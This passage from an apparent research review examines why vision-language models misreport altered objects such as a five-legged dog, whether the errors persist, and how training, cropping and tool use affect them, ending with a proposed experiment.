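On scanned documents, the same calculation gives $1.44 \times 0.661 \approx 0.95$, and the model slightly favored the picture. The passages had an advantage because they state an answer outright, while the model has to work out an answer from the picture.

This design distinguishes weak evidence from evidence given a low weight, which most tests of conflict can't do. It doesn't show whether the visual evidence is weak because the encoder missed something or because the language model couldn't use it, since $e_V$ comes from the full model's answers. The researchers also didn't vary $\pi_0$ independently. That term may be very large for the five-legged dog, so applying the formula to altered objects would be a useful next experiment.

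### Whether these errors mark a lasting limit

Models from several companies made these errors in 2024 and 2025, which is some evidence that the weakness will last. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's 2026 benchmark of simple questions, visual errors still accounted for most of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with them than with errors about text. Telling models to look carefully hardly improved their results on altered objects. Larger models may not solve the problem either, since Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models gave the expected but wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

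The usual design of these models could explain this persistence. The language model learns from a large amount of text that dogs have four legs before it sees any images. If the image encoder already passes on the extra leg on a dog in a picture, a sharper encoder won't correct the answer, and further reasoning in words may only build on the expectation of four legs. On this view, developers can train away particular mistakes, but new objects will keep producing the same kind of error.

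The opposing argument is that developers have rarely trained or equipped models for these tasks. Almost every dog in ordinary training pictures has four legs, so a model can do well in training without counting them. The likely causes listed in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* include a lack of training that requires models to change their answers when the picture changes. Two models trained explicitly to count, Molmo-72B and the much smaller Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on the altered objects, about twice the average of the five leading models.

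Training has reduced other visual errors too. Zhou and colleagues cut distraction by 29% to 51% in all seven of their models, while scores on standard tests fell by 0.1 points. Singla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding correct answers, and report improvement on all four types of new question and on a separate set of pictures. The rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games is another reason not to assume that any current failure is permanent.

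Resolution and tool use affect accuracy in some cases. *SemVink* (2025) describes pictures with hidden content that people notice from a distance. Models missed it at full size but found it after a program shrank the picture, so more detail doesn't always help. For questions about the altered objects, o4-mini could use code to crop and enlarge the pictures. It did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 23% to 25%. It was more accurate when it used the tools for longer.

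Cropping alone is unlikely to be enough. Removing the background did roughly what an ideal cropping tool would do, and the five models still got 62% of the answers wrong. The training results are stronger evidence that the errors can be reduced, especially because the improvements carried over to new material. But those results come mostly from small models, and none of the methods came close to eliminating the errors. The controlled studies also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how much of the problem remains in those models.

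Researchers could test the explanations against each other with three versions of the same model. One would have a better encoder, one would have to crop and enlarge the relevant area before every answer, and one would be trained on altered animals and logos. Researchers would then test all three on types of objects left out of that training, such as clocks with 13 hour marks and hands with six fingers, mixed with ordinary clocks and hands.

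If the better encoder or the cropping removed the errors, the original model was probably missing visual detail. If only the training removed them, and it worked on clocks and hands too, the model already had the detail but needed to learn to use it. If training corrected the errors on animals and logos but not those on clocks and hands, even after training on many more kinds of object, that would be strong evidence of a lasting weakness. The ordinary objects are necessary because a model could otherwise score well by learning to add one to the usual number.
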